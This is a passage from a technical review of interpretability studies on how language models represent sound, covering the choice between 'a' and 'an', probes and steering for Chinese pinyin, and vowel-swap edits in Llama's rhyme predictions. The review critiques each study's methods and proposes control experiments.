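Versions of one invented word thus differ only in $\alpha$. Kim and Lee tried 30 values, from somewhat below the average for real words that start with a consonant to somewhat above the average for those that start with a vowel. They assigned the vector to an unused token, put that token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", and asked for a translation beginning "I saw". Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so nothing else in the prompt favoured either.

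The measure was $P(\text{an}) - P(\text{a})$, the difference between the two articles' probabilities as the next token. In all three models, it was strongly negative near the consonant average and became positive near the vowel average. The top prediction was "a" for almost all the invented words at the consonant end and "an" for most of them at the vowel end. The preference for "an" was weaker, probably because "a" is much more common in English. Only about a fifth of the training words start with a vowel sound.

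This is good evidence that the models use **d**, and that they apply it to any word instead of keeping a separate rule for each. The invented vectors were about as far from the centre of the vocabulary as real ones, and the effect appeared even though they had no close neighbours there. In Llama, their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words (1 means the same direction).

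But the test leaves out half of what Berko's speakers did, which was to hear a sound and work out the ending from it. Kim and Lee set each invented word's value on **d** in advance, so they tested the step from **d** to the article but not how real words get their value. A model could learn that value word by word, from whether each word followed "a" or "an" in its training text, and still pass.

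### Choosing the article before the word

A model has to choose between "a" and "an" before the next word is in the text, so that word's embedding can't influence the choice. Kim and Lee suggest that the model predicts the coming word internally and uses the sound of the predicted word.

They tested this with FutureLens, a method for reading a later token from a model's current state. Let $h_t^\ell$ be the vector after layer $\ell$ at the position where the model predicts the article. For each layer they trained a linear map

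$$F_\ell(h_t^\ell) = W_\ell h_t^\ell + b_\ell$$

to match the final vector one position later, from which the model predicts the noun or adjective after the article. In the late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five about 90% of the time, well above the figure for other randomly chosen positions. This is a best case, since Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's top predictions for both the article and the following word were right.

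They then used the map in reverse, which they could do with its transpose because they had restricted $W_\ell$ to rotations and reflections. $W_\ell^\top \mathbf{d}$ should therefore be the direction in the earlier vector that corresponds to **d** in the predicted word. They replaced each vector's component along that direction with the average for the other article. In the late layers, this flipped the model's top choice of article in roughly 84 to 90% of cases. Results were similar in Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, where 86.1% of choices flipped near the end of its 80 layers.

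These flips could also occur without the model using sound. By the late layers, the vector probably already contains the model's choice between "a" and "an". That choice helps predict the next word, because a word after "an" almost certainly starts with a vowel sound. When Kim and Lee trained $W_\ell$ to predict the next word, it could therefore have learned to turn the choice of article into a value on **d**. Running $W_\ell$ backwards would then give the direction of that choice, and pushing the vector along it would flip the article. The flips also appear later in the network than the prediction of the coming word, which fits this explanation at least as well as one based on sound. Kim and Lee call their method a limited account of what the model computes.

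*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives better evidence that the coming word matters. It tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". Using transcoders, auxiliary models that break a layer's computation into many mostly inactive units, it found units for "accountant" that were already active before the article. Setting such units to zero lowered the probability of "an". When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five greatly raised the probability of "an". Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, so the coming word seems to matter mainly when it has to overcome the default "a".

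Hanna and Ameisen picked these units by their connection to the word "accountant", so a direction for choosing between "a" and "an" can't explain the result. But their experiment doesn't show whether the model gets from "accountant" to "an" through a representation of sound or through a learned link between the two words.

The two studies also seem to disagree about the model size required. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an", while the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Kim and Lee report the full mechanism in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but their filter had removed the cases those models got wrong, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A small model might use the coming word to choose between "a" and "an" when the context makes that word obvious, but fall back on "a" when it has to work the word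 out from a definition.

### Turkish and three other languages

Kim and Lee repeated the invented-word test in four more languages, with a different model for each.

| Language | Alternating forms | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | object particle *-eul* / *-reul* | whether the noun ends in a consonant |
| Turkish | locative suffix ("at", "in") *-de*, *-te* / *-da*, *-ta* | whether the preceding vowel is front or back |
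| Italian | *un* / *uno* ("a") | which consonants the next word starts with |
| French | *le*, *la* / *l'* ("the") | whether the next word starts with a vowel |

Changing the amount of the learned direction shifted the preferred form in all four. The reverse-mapping experiment also worked for the French and Italian articles, which come before the word that determines their form. It was less effective than in English, flipping 74.9% of French choices and 66.3% of Italian ones.

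Only the Turkish case concerns what kind of vowel a word contains. It is an example of vowel harmony, in which the vowel of a suffix agrees with the vowel before it. "At home" is *evde*, with front vowels throughout, and "at school" is *okulda*, which takes *-da* because /u/ is a back vowel. So the direction that Kim and Lee found for Turkish corresponds to backness, one of the two axes of the vowel chart. Turkish has four front vowels and four back vowels, and this direction only places a word in one of those groups, so it doesn't identify a specific vowel.

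Sound and spelling are also hard to separate in Turkish, which writes each vowel with its own letter. A direction for back vowels could equally be a direction for the letters *a*, *ı*, *o* and *u*. Kim and Lee used a set of exceptions for English but report no such set for the four languages. Turkish does have exceptions, such as the loanword *saat* ("hour"), which is written with two back vowels but takes the front suffix, *saatte*. Words like this could show whether a model follows the letters or the suffix that usually follows the word, but they wouldn't show that it represents the vowel's sound.

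### A direction that the models don't use for questions about sound

If **d** represented sound in general, changing it should also change a model's answers to questions about pronunciation. Kim and Lee tested this on the same 500 invented English words with two yes-or-no questions, one about whether the noun began with a consonant sound and the other about whether it began with a vowel sound. Changing $\alpha$ had only weak effects, and the answers did not move steadily in the expected direction.

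Kim and Lee describe this as a dissociation between the information a model uses to generate text and its answers to questions about sounds. They point out that the two abilities can come from different evidence. A model can learn which article to use from the words that follow articles, and learn about pronunciation from texts that describe it.

That explanation fits the view that **d** marks which article a word takes, but the failure alone is weak evidence. Models with one to three billion parameters may answer such questions badly even for familiar words, and Kim and Lee give no scores for real words like "apple" in the same prompt. If the models can't do the task at all, changing the embedding wouldn't help.

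So the English result clearly depends on more than first letters, possibly on a representation of sound. That explanation has passed only one kind of test, though, and the test uses the same choice between "a" and "an" that supplied the labels.

### Chinese characters and their pronunciations

Chinese characters are not spelled with letters, which makes it easier to separate a model's knowledge of sound from its knowledge of spelling. Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) studied 17 models this way in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*. They built PinyinBench, a benchmark of 38,183 pairs of sentences about how characters sound. Pinyin is the standard system for writing Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters.

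A Mandarin syllable has up to three parts. The initial is the consonant at the start, if there is one. The final is everything after it, and the tone is the pitch pattern over the syllable. In *bǎi*, the initial is *b*, the final is *ai*, and the mark over the *a* shows the third of four tones. Changing only the tone can give a different word, as with *bái* ("white") and *bài* ("bow").

Many Chinese characters contain a component that hints at their pronunciation. For example, 包 (*bāo*) appears inside 抱 (*bào*). Yue and colleagues think language models are unlikely to rely on these hints, because the models often fail to break characters into their components.

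Pinyin itself is a larger problem because it is an alphabetic spelling that appears in training text, so a model could store a character's pinyin letters instead of its sound. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 treated *qù* and *gǔ* as rhyming, apparently because pinyin writes both with a *u*. But *gǔ* has the back vowel /u/, while *qù* has the front vowel /y/, as in French *tu*. Ji and colleagues took their labels from IPA transcriptions, which keep these vowels apart. For most finals, though, pinyin and IPA distinguish the same sounds, so a probe that had found only pinyin letters would still score well. Their results therefore can't fully separate sound from romanized spelling.

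### Which differences in sound the models notice

The main task in PinyinBench is to pick which of two characters sounds exactly like a given one. The other character differs in a controlled way. A random guess would be right half the time.

| What differs in the wrong answer (accuracy, %) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, final and tone | 76.8 | 78.7 | 88.2 | 98.4 |
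| Initial only | 67.7 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 92.3 |
| Final only | 66.7 | 69.1 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Tone only | 54.7 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 72.7 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored above 90% in every condition except the one in which only the tone differed, where it scored 72.7%. Ji and colleagues describe that contrast as extremely easy for people. The text-only Qwen models scored close to chance on tone at every size.

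The columns aren't fully comparable. For the text-only Qwen models, Ji and colleagues compared the probabilities of two complete sentences, one true and one false, while the other two models answered multiple-choice questions. Sentence probabilities also depend heavily on how common the characters are. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by about 20 points when the wrong character's frequency relative to the right one increased by one standard deviation, but rose by only about 5 points when the difference between the two pronunciations increased by one standard deviation. The Qwen scores therefore probably understate what those models store about sound.

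Ji and colleagues also tested characters with more than one reading, such as 长, which is *zhǎng* when it means "grow" and *cháng* in the name of the Yangtze. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 86.4% of the time when the wrong answer was a reading the character never has, but only 59.0% of the time when it was the character's other reading. The model seems to store pronunciation more by written character than by the spoken word the character stands for in a given sentence. English has similar cases, such as "lead", which has different vowels as a metal and as a verb.

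### Probing initials, finals and tones

Ji and colleagues trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B's vectors for 2,300 characters, each with only one reading. They tested the probes on held-out characters and measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over all classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. At their best layers, the probes reached 0.736 for initials (22 classes, including one for syllables with no initial), 0.667 for finals (31 classes) and 0.695 for tones (4 classes).

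Selectivity, the probe's score minus its score on shuffled labels, was 0.708 for initials, 0.708 for finals and 0.482 for tones. The figure for finals is inconsistent with the score of 0.667 above, since selectivity can't be higher than the score itself. A value around 0.65 would be more plausible. Selectivity is lower for tones partly because a probe choosing among only four tones does fairly well on shuffled labels by chance.

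Tone was already easy to read from the embedding and improved only a little in later layers. Initials and finals were much harder to read from the embedding but improved sharply with depth. The embedding may still contain more information about them than the probes found. Before training each probe, Ji and colleagues reduced every vector to the 32 dimensions along which the characters varied most, and information about sound might lie in the thousands of dimensions they left out.

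The results for finals come closest to vowels, but a final usually contains more than a vowel. It can include a glide before the main vowel and an *n*, an *ng* or a second vowel sound after it, so a probe could separate *bān* from *bāi* by detecting the *n*. Finals also don't correspond exactly to rhymes. Ji and colleagues count 39 finals in Mandarin, while Yue and colleagues sort all its syllables into 18 rhyme groups. Comparing finals that differ only in the main vowel, as in *bàn* and *bèn*, would test vowels more directly, but Ji and colleagues don't report those separately.

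### Pushing a character towards another sound

To test whether the model uses a character's initial, final and tone, Ji and colleagues built steering vectors, which they could add to the model's vectors to change its output. To get from the initial *j* to *l*, for example, they took pairs of characters that differ only in that initial, such as *jí* and *lí*, and averaged the differences between their vectors:

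$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}} \left(\bar h_b - \bar h_a\right),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs. They then asked Qwen2.5-7B for a character with the same initial as *jí* and added $\alpha v$ to the vector of *jí* while the model was running. The score is the total probability of characters with the new initial minus that of characters with the old one, at whichever strength $\alpha$ worked best. A score of 0 means that the two groups are equally probable.

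Over 82 such changes, the average score across the embedding and three internal layers was 0.52 for initials, 0.40 for finals and 0.16 for tones. At a fourth internal layer, nearer the end of the network, all three scores were negative, so the new class stayed behind the old one. By that layer the information may already have moved to the position where the model predicts its answer, though Ji and colleagues don't test this.

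The steering vectors also promoted characters that were not used to build them. In six changes of initial, 76 to 85% of the other characters with the new initial became more probable. Ji and colleagues report this check only for initials, so the evidence that a vector for a final works across all characters with that final is weaker.

The changes of final are the most relevant to vowels. The strongest, from /u/ to /aʊ/, scored 0.63 and replaces a simple vowel with a diphthong. The next, from /jɛn/ to /joʊ/, scored 0.57 and changes the vowel but also removes an *n*. These results show that the model's answers depend on something tied to the ending of the syllable, but not that the model can swap a vowel while keeping everything around it. McLaughlin and colleagues attempt that kind of swap in their experiment on English rhymes.

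Steering barely changed the tone of the model's answers. A shortage of examples can't be the reason, because the tone vectors used about 144 pairs each, compared with about 10 for finals. The effect may be weak because steering can change the tone of an answer only if the model takes tone into account, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly did so in the homophone test. Stating the tone by number in the prompt helped somewhat, raising the average probability of the target tone from 0.35 to 0.41. An even split over the four tones would give 0.25.

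### What training on audio changed

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is in the same family as Qwen2.5-7B but was also trained on audio. Ji and colleagues could read all three parts of the syllable more accurately from its vectors, and finals improved the most. It also scored higher on homophones, although the different question format may explain some of that increase.

The multimodal model was no easier to steer than the text-only model. At layer 8, it scored 0.41 for initials and 0.36 for finals, compared with 0.53 and 0.40 for the text-only model. Scores for tone were low in both models. On tone-only homophones, the multimodal model reached only 59.0%, even though recordings make tone directly available. Ji and colleagues attribute these differences to multimodal training as a whole, since the two models differ in more than their exposure to speech.

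Yue and colleagues found a possible reason why hearing speech helps so little. They gave recordings of words to a later model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and asked which sounded most alike. In much of its written reasoning, the model first transcribed the recordings into characters and then compared their pinyin.

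## What happens to the predicted rhymes when one vowel is swapped for another?

McLaughlin and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for words that rhyme with "leet". Before the first layer ran, they subtracted the phoneme vector for /i/ from the embedding of "leet" and added the one for /ɛ/. As they made this change larger, the model shifted from predicting words with /i/ to predicting words with /ɛ/. But when they tried to replace the /o/ of "store" with /ɛ/, small changes led the model to predict words with /i/, a vowel they had neither subtracted nor added.

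### The edit

Let $E$ be the embedding of the starting word, $\xi$ the phoneme vector (the probe's row) of its own vowel and $\mu$ that of another vowel. The edited embedding is

$$E' = E + c(\mu - \xi),$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the prompt keeps its normal embeddings, and all sixteen layers then run as usual. The starting word is always a single token with one vowel sound.

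Setting $c = 1$ does not necessarily produce a complete swap, because $c$ has no natural unit. The lengths of $\mu$ and $\xi$ depend on how the probe's training went, so the same $c$ can make a large change for one pair of vowels and a small one for another.

For a phoneme with row $w_k$, the edit changes the probe's score by

$$c\,(w_k \cdot \mu - w_k \cdot \xi).$$

Swapping one vowel for another raises the new vowel's score and lowers the old one's, unless the two vectors overlap heavily. The same formula applies to the other 42 phonemes, including all the consonants. A phoneme's score stays the same only if its row overlaps equally with both vowel vectors, and there is no reason to expect the overlaps to be exactly equal. The effect on Llama's predicted rhyme is harder to calculate, because sixteen nonlinear layers lie between the embedding and the prediction.

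### From "leet" to words with /ɛ/

"Leet", computer slang derived from "elite", rhymes with "meet". When McLaughlin and colleagues applied the edit, the predicted words changed from ones containing /i/ to ones containing /ɛ/ as $c$ grew, and other vowels rarely appeared.

This is fairly strong evidence that the model's rhyming depends on something along $\mu - \xi$, even though they report no comparison with random edits. Almost any large change to the embedding could stop the model from rhyming with "leet", but a change that only did damage would not be expected to favour /ɛ/ over every other vowel.

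The edit could still be changing a representation of spelling rather than sound. Removing one *e* from "leet" gives "let", whose most obvious rhymes ("bet", "get", "met") all end in *-et*, so an edit that changed *ee* to *e* would produce the same list. Predictions such as "sweat", "threat" and "debt" would be more informative, since they rhyme with "let" without ending in *-et*. McLaughlin and colleagues do not sort the predictions by spelling. They report that the prediction "tends to" switch, but not for what share of starting words it does.

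### Do the final consonants survive?

A perfect rhyme for the edited word must end in /ɛt/. "Bed" and "men" have the right vowel but the wrong consonant, so they are at most assonant rhymes. The colours mark only the vowel, and McLaughlin and colleagues do not report how many predictions keep the final /t/. Their result therefore covers the vowels in the predicted words but leaves open whether the model treats the edited vector as a word ending in /ɛt/.

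A larger $c$ would probably degrade the information about consonants, for two reasons. First, the edit changes the probe's score for /t/ whenever the row for /t/ overlaps more with one vowel vector than with the other. Second, Llama rescales the running vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. If the edit is perpendicular to the original embedding and three times as long, rescaling shrinks the original embedding, including its consonant information, to about a third of its former size. With a very strong edit, the later layers would receive nearly identical vectors for "leet", "meek" and "seen".

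Counting the final consonants at each strength $c$ would settle this. The strongest evidence for separate vowel representations would be a range of strengths at which nearly all the predictions have the new vowel but keep the old final consonant.

### "Store" and the unexpected /i/

The swap from /o/ to /ɛ/ was less clean, because at small values of $c$ the model predicted words with /i/ for "store". McLaughlin and colleagues report the same for several other starting words with /o/. They write that vowels outside the swapped pair appear at the fringes of some swaps, and that a given pair often brings out the same extra vowels, whatever the consonants of the starting word. They give no figures for how many starting words they tried, how many vowel pairs produced a third vowel, or how probable the unexpected words were.

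The standard vowel chart doesn't explain the /i/. From /o/ to /ɛ/, the tongue moves forward and somewhat down, and the halfway point is near the middle of the chart, around the first vowel in "about". /i/ is at the high front corner of the chart, so it can't lie between any two other vowels.

McLaughlin and colleagues take the consistent patterns as a sign that vowels are meaningfully related to one another in the embedding space. On this reading, Llama has its own arrangement of vowels, and an edit that moves only part of the way from one vowel to another can produce a neighbouring third vowel. The patterns led them to look for vowels that lie along straight lines, and then to map Llama's vowels. They recommend that researchers who edit other kinds of information also look for such third-party effects.

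The same third vowel appears with different starting words, which is evidence against a quirk of "store". But several other explanations also predict that swapping a given pair of vowels will keep producing the same third vowel.

### How a third vowel can take the lead

The third vowel can come out on top even if the edit does nothing to it. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is one candidate word for each of three vowels, and their scores depend on $c$ as follows:

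$$\text{old} = 5 - 3c, \qquad \text{third} = 4, \qquad \text{new} = 2c.$$

| $c$ | Old vowel | Third vowel | New vowel | Probability of the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 27% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 79% |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | −4 | 4 | 6 | 12% |

The probabilities are a softmax over the scores of these three words alone. The third vowel leads from $c = 1/3$ to $c = 2$, and its probability rises to nearly three times its original value, although its score doesn't change. It ranked second before the edit, and it takes the lead because the old vowel's score falls below its own before the new vowel's score rises above it.

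If the third vowel had a constant score of 1, it would never lead, because the old and new vowels tie at $c = 1$ with a score of 2 each, and at every other strength one of them scores higher than 2. To lead at any strength, the third vowel must outscore both of the others at the strength where they tie. This also holds when the third vowel's score changes with $c$, provided it rises more slowly than the new vowel's and falls more slowly than the old vowel's.

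A third vowel that starts far behind can therefore still lead if the edit raises it. With a score of $1 + 1.5c$, it leads from about $c = 0.9$ to $c = 2$. The unedited model's predictions should differ between these two routes. If /i/ was already the runner-up, words with /i/ should rank high for "store" at $c = 0$. That wouldn't be very surprising for a model of this size. When McLaughlin and colleagues manually checked 100 randomly chosen words without any edit, they found a correct rhyme among the ten most probable tokens only 55% of the time.

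The same arithmetic counts against the simplest version of the idea that /i/ lies between /o/ and /ɛ/. Suppose each vowel's score depends only on how far the edited embedding points along that vowel's vector. A vowel exactly halfway between the other two then gets the average of their scores, which is $2.5 - 0.5c$ in the example. An average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers, so the halfway vowel never leads and can only tie with the others at $c = 1$. To lead, it needs some other advantage, such as a higher starting score. If the model instead picked the vowel whose vector was nearest to the edited embedding, the halfway vowel would win in the middle of the swap without that advantage. Nobody has shown which of these is closer to what Llama does.

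### The gap between probe weights and encoding directions

Subtracting a row of the probe may do more than remove a vowel. The row detects the vowel well, but the direction that best detects a vowel can be quite different from the direction along which the model stores it.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest case, one channel records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the classifier gives the two channels equally large weights even though the second contains none of the signal.

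A linear classifier can give an irrelevant channel a larger weight than a relevant one. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes with averages of $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, which differ only in the first channel. Within each class, the two channels vary together. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, because the second channel helps to cancel noise in the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. Editing a representation along these weights would change the irrelevant channel twice as much as the relevant one.

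Haufe and colleagues also derived a way to convert the weights of a linear model into what they call activation patterns, which show how strongly each channel reflects the thing detected:

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

Here $W$ holds the weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance of the model's outputs. In the two-channel example, the result is proportional to $(1, 0)$, the same direction as the difference between the class averages. Applying the conversion to Llama would require only the word embeddings and the probe that McLaughlin and colleagues already had.

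A second invented example shows how this gap could produce a third vowel. Suppose an embedding has just three numbers. Words with /o/ have the embedding $(1, 0, 0)$, words with /i/ have $(1, 1, 0)$ and words with /ɛ/ have $(0, 0, 1)$, so /o/ and /i/ share the first feature. A probe can detect /o/ perfectly with $\xi = (1, -1, 0)$, because the negative weight cancels the first feature in words with /i/. For /ɛ/ it can use $\mu = (0, 0, 1)$. Editing a word with /o/ then gives

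$$(1, 0, 0) + c(\mu - \xi) = (1 - c,\; c,\; c).$$

The second number, which only words with /i/ have, rises exactly as fast as the number for /ɛ/. This increase comes entirely from subtracting $\xi$, because subtracting a negative weight adds the feature. Using the difference between the average embeddings, $(0, 0, 1) - (1, 0, 0)$, would instead give $(1 - c, 0, c)$, and /i/ would not appear.

The size of the gap for Llama's vowels is unknown, but it can be very large in other cases. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes trained to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so the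 two directions had rather little in common. The activation pattern was nearly the same as the difference of class means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also depended more than the activation pattern did on which questions were in the training data.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested what this means for edits. They compared directions of the form

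$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages of two classes and $\Sigma_W$ describes how much the vectors vary within a class. At low $\lambda$ the direction corrects strongly for that variation, as a good classifier does. At high $\lambda$ it approaches the plain difference of means. To make the comparison fair, they measured how much each edit changed a model's predictions on unrelated sentences and compared directions at the same level of disturbance.

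In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was never the best for changing it. The best directions for editing were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means at the same level of disturbance. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, so how much worse a probe direction is for editing varies a lot between concepts.

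If vowels are more like truthfulness, an edit along the probe's rows has to change the embedding more to bring in the new vowel, which can cause more unwanted changes. Sadeghi and Becker studied later layers, used directions from a formula rather than trained rows like the phoneme probe's, and did not examine which third concepts their edits brought in. The overlap explanation for "store" is therefore plausible but untested. It also resembles the "meaningful relationships" reading, because overlapping rows are a kind of relationship between vowels. But in the three-number example, /i/ appears only because of how the probe separates the vowels.

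### Shared letters, scarce rhymes and common words

Spelling may also explain the shift from /o/ to /i/. Nearly all one-syllable English words with /i/ contain an *e* ("see", "sea", "me", "field"), and so do most words with /ɛ/. If the vector for /ɛ/ partly encodes the letter *e*, adding it will also favour words with /i/. The overlap is especially large before /r/, where "near" and "bear" share a spelled ending, as do "here" and "there". A small edit could therefore produce /i/ words first, because some of them had higher scores to begin with, while a larger edit would produce /ɛ/ words.

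The /r/ in "store" also matters because few vowels can come before /r/ at the end of a one-syllable word in American English. "Store" contrasts with "steer", "stare", "star" and "stir", and with little else. (Dictionaries disagree on whether the vowel of "steer" is /i/ or /ɪ/.) If the edit leaves the final consonant unchanged and the model moves away from /o/, few vowels remain, and only three besides the new vowel, /i/. The model would then produce /i/ about a third of the time by chance.

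McLaughlin and colleagues say that the pattern does not depend on the consonants of the starting word. This would be ruled out if the starting words ended in a variety of consonants, but they do not list the words. If requiring a single vowel sound excluded words with the diphthong /oʊ/, such as "tone", most of the remaining words would be like "more", "door" and "four", which begin differently but all end in /r/.

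Word frequency could also favour /i/. Partway through a swap, the embedding may give weak evidence for both vowels, and the model may default to words that are common in lists of rhymes or in English generally. "Me", "see" and "tree" are all frequent words with many rhymes. The constant score of 4 in the worked example above could represent this default. If this explanation is right, many different swaps should produce /i/.

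The result for "leet" doesn't count against a default to /i/. That edit removed /i/, so any prediction with /i/ would have looked like a leftover of the old vowel rather than a default. A swap that doesn't involve /i/, such as /u/ to /a/, would be a better test.

### Vectors that belong to no real word

Any edit with $c$ above zero produces a vector that isn't in the model's embedding table, so the model never received it in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how such vectors can mislead researchers by activating "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive for ordinary inputs of that kind but affect the output after an intervention. The edited model then computes its answer differently from how it would for ordinary words. Vectors outside the normal range can also be harmless.

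This is probably not the main explanation for "store". The /i/ appeared at small strengths, when the vector was still closest to that of the real word. Kim and Lee's invented words also led to sensible choices between "a" and "an", even though they had no close neighbours among the real embeddings. Still, it is hard to judge whether a strength is small, because $c$ has no natural unit. Reporting the length of each edit relative to the original embedding, and the distance from the result to the nearest real words, would make it possible to judge.

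The edit follows a straight line, but the embeddings of real words might lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight-line edits with edits that follow the manifold, the curved surface on which a model's normal activations lie. If Llama's vowels lay on a curve that ran from /o/ through /i/ to /ɛ/, an edit along the curve would pass through /i/, but a straight-line edit could miss it. A straight-line edit can also produce a vowel that isn't really between the other two.

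### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most basic control is a random edit of the same length. If random edits also shift the predictions for "store" towards /i/, then the shift is weak evidence about the vectors for /o/ and /ɛ/. An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker shows why this control matters. They pushed three models towards "unknown" and counted how often this replaced an uncertain wrong answer with a refusal to answer. The share of such refusals rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so in the second model it had almost a third of the effect.

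In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vowel vector, which makes it a rather weak control. Swapping two consonants that don't occur in the word would be a stricter one, because the edit would come from the same probe and be similar in kind, but wouldn't be expected to change the vowel.

The next step is to replace the rows of the probe with differences of means. The simplest version subtracts the average embedding of words with /o/ from the average for words with /ɛ/. Pairs that differ only in the vowel would be better, like the pairs of Chinese syllables that Ji and colleagues used to build their steering vectors. If /i/ then disappears from the predicted rhymes, the probe's rows were probably responsible for it. Adding $\mu$ and subtracting $\xi$ in separate runs would show which half of the edit introduced /i/.

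A difference between the means for two vowels can still reflect spelling, so the words need to be matched for spelling. This is easy for /i/ and /ɛ/, because *ea* spells both. Subtracting the average for "bead", "dream" and "heat" from the average for "head", "bread" and "sweat" gives a direction in which the *ea* cancels out. /o/ and /ɛ/ share almost no spellings, so for that swap it would be more practical to check whether the edit also promotes words with /i/ but no *e*, such as "ski", and words with *e* but neither vowel, such as "her".

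Running the swap backwards, from /ɛ/ to /o/, is an easy way to test some of the explanations against each other. This reverses the sign of $\mu - \xi$, so it lowers anything that the original edit raised. A vowel between /o/ and /ɛ/ should appear in the predicted rhymes whichever way the swap runs.

| Why /i/ appears | Random edit of equal length | Difference of means | Swap from /ɛ/ to /o/ |
|---|---|---|---|
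| It lies between /o/ and /ɛ/ | no /i/ expected | /i/ | /i/ |
| The probe's rows overlap | no /i/ expected | little or no /i/ | /i/ pushed down |
| /i/ and /ɛ/ share spellings | no /i/ expected | /i/, unless spelling is matched | /i/ pushed down |
| /i/ was already the runner-up | /i/ | /i/ | /i/, if it is the runner-up there too |

Each entry shows what one explanation predicts if it is the only cause, and a mixture of causes would make the predictions less distinct. The entries also leave out how the layers transform the embedding.

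A more convincing test would be to write down predictions for every pair of vowels before running the model. McLaughlin and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation after they saw the /i/, so the swap from /o/ to /ɛ/ can't also test that explanation. The five vowels /i/, /ɛ/, /a/, /o/ and /u/ give 20 ordered swaps, each with three possible third vowels. Random guessing would be right in about a third of the swaps that produce a third vowel. The overlaps between phoneme vectors, the spelling of the words and the model's unedited predictions each give a different list of guesses, and researchers could compare the accuracy of these lists on the same 20 swaps.

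## Are a model's vowels arranged like the human vowel chart?

The unexpected /i/ in the rhymes for "store" led McLaughlin and colleagues to examine how Llama's vowels are arranged. They reduced the phoneme vectors to a two-dimensional map and compared it with the IPA chart. The map mostly separates front vowels from back ones and partly matches the chart on vowel height. But Rosenberg found in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987) that English spelling alone gives a rather similar map.

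### From 2,048 dimensions to two

A phoneme vector has 2,048 entries, so a flat map has to leave out almost everything. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way of choosing what to keep. It treats a set of vectors as a cloud of points and finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to that one, and so on. For $N$ vectors $r_n$ with average $m$, the first principal component, PC1, is the unit vector $v_1$ that maximizes

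$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(v_1\cdot(r_n-m)\big)^2.$$

McLaughlin and colleagues did not fit the PCA to the phoneme vectors themselves. They ran the rhyming prompt with 5,742 different words and recorded the output of the phoneme mover head, an attention head that copies sound information from the given word to the position where the model predicts the rhyme. They fitted the PCA to those outputs and then placed each phoneme vector $w_k$ on the resulting map, at the coordinates

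$$\big(v_1\cdot(w_k-m),\; v_2\cdot(w_k-m)\big).$$

PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. For raw embeddings, those might reflect word frequency or grammar. The head's outputs seem to encode mostly sound, so their main directions are more likely to reflect sound.

Vectors from the embedding layer can be placed on a map made from a head in layer 12 because embeddings and head outputs are both vectors in the residual stream, with the same 2,048 coordinates. Llama-3.2-1B also uses a single table for its embeddings and its output vectors, so a head that directly promotes "keen" has to add a vector that points partly in the direction of that word's embedding.

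The signs of the coordinates are arbitrary because $-v_1$ fits the data exactly as well as $v_1$, so only the arrangement of the vowels relative to one another matters.

### The map and its exceptions

Front vowels tend to have positive values on PC1 and PC2, and back vowels negative ones. Central vowels, such as the first vowel in "about", lie near zero. Within each group, PC2 rises as the vowel gets lower, so /ɛ/ has a higher value than /i/. PC2 therefore mixes the two axes of the IPA chart, running roughly from high back vowels to low front ones.

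McLaughlin and colleagues found that voiced consonants like /b/, /d/ and /z/ differ consistently along PC3 from their voiceless partners /p/, /t/ and /s/. The vocal folds vibrate for voiced consonants but not for voiceless ones.

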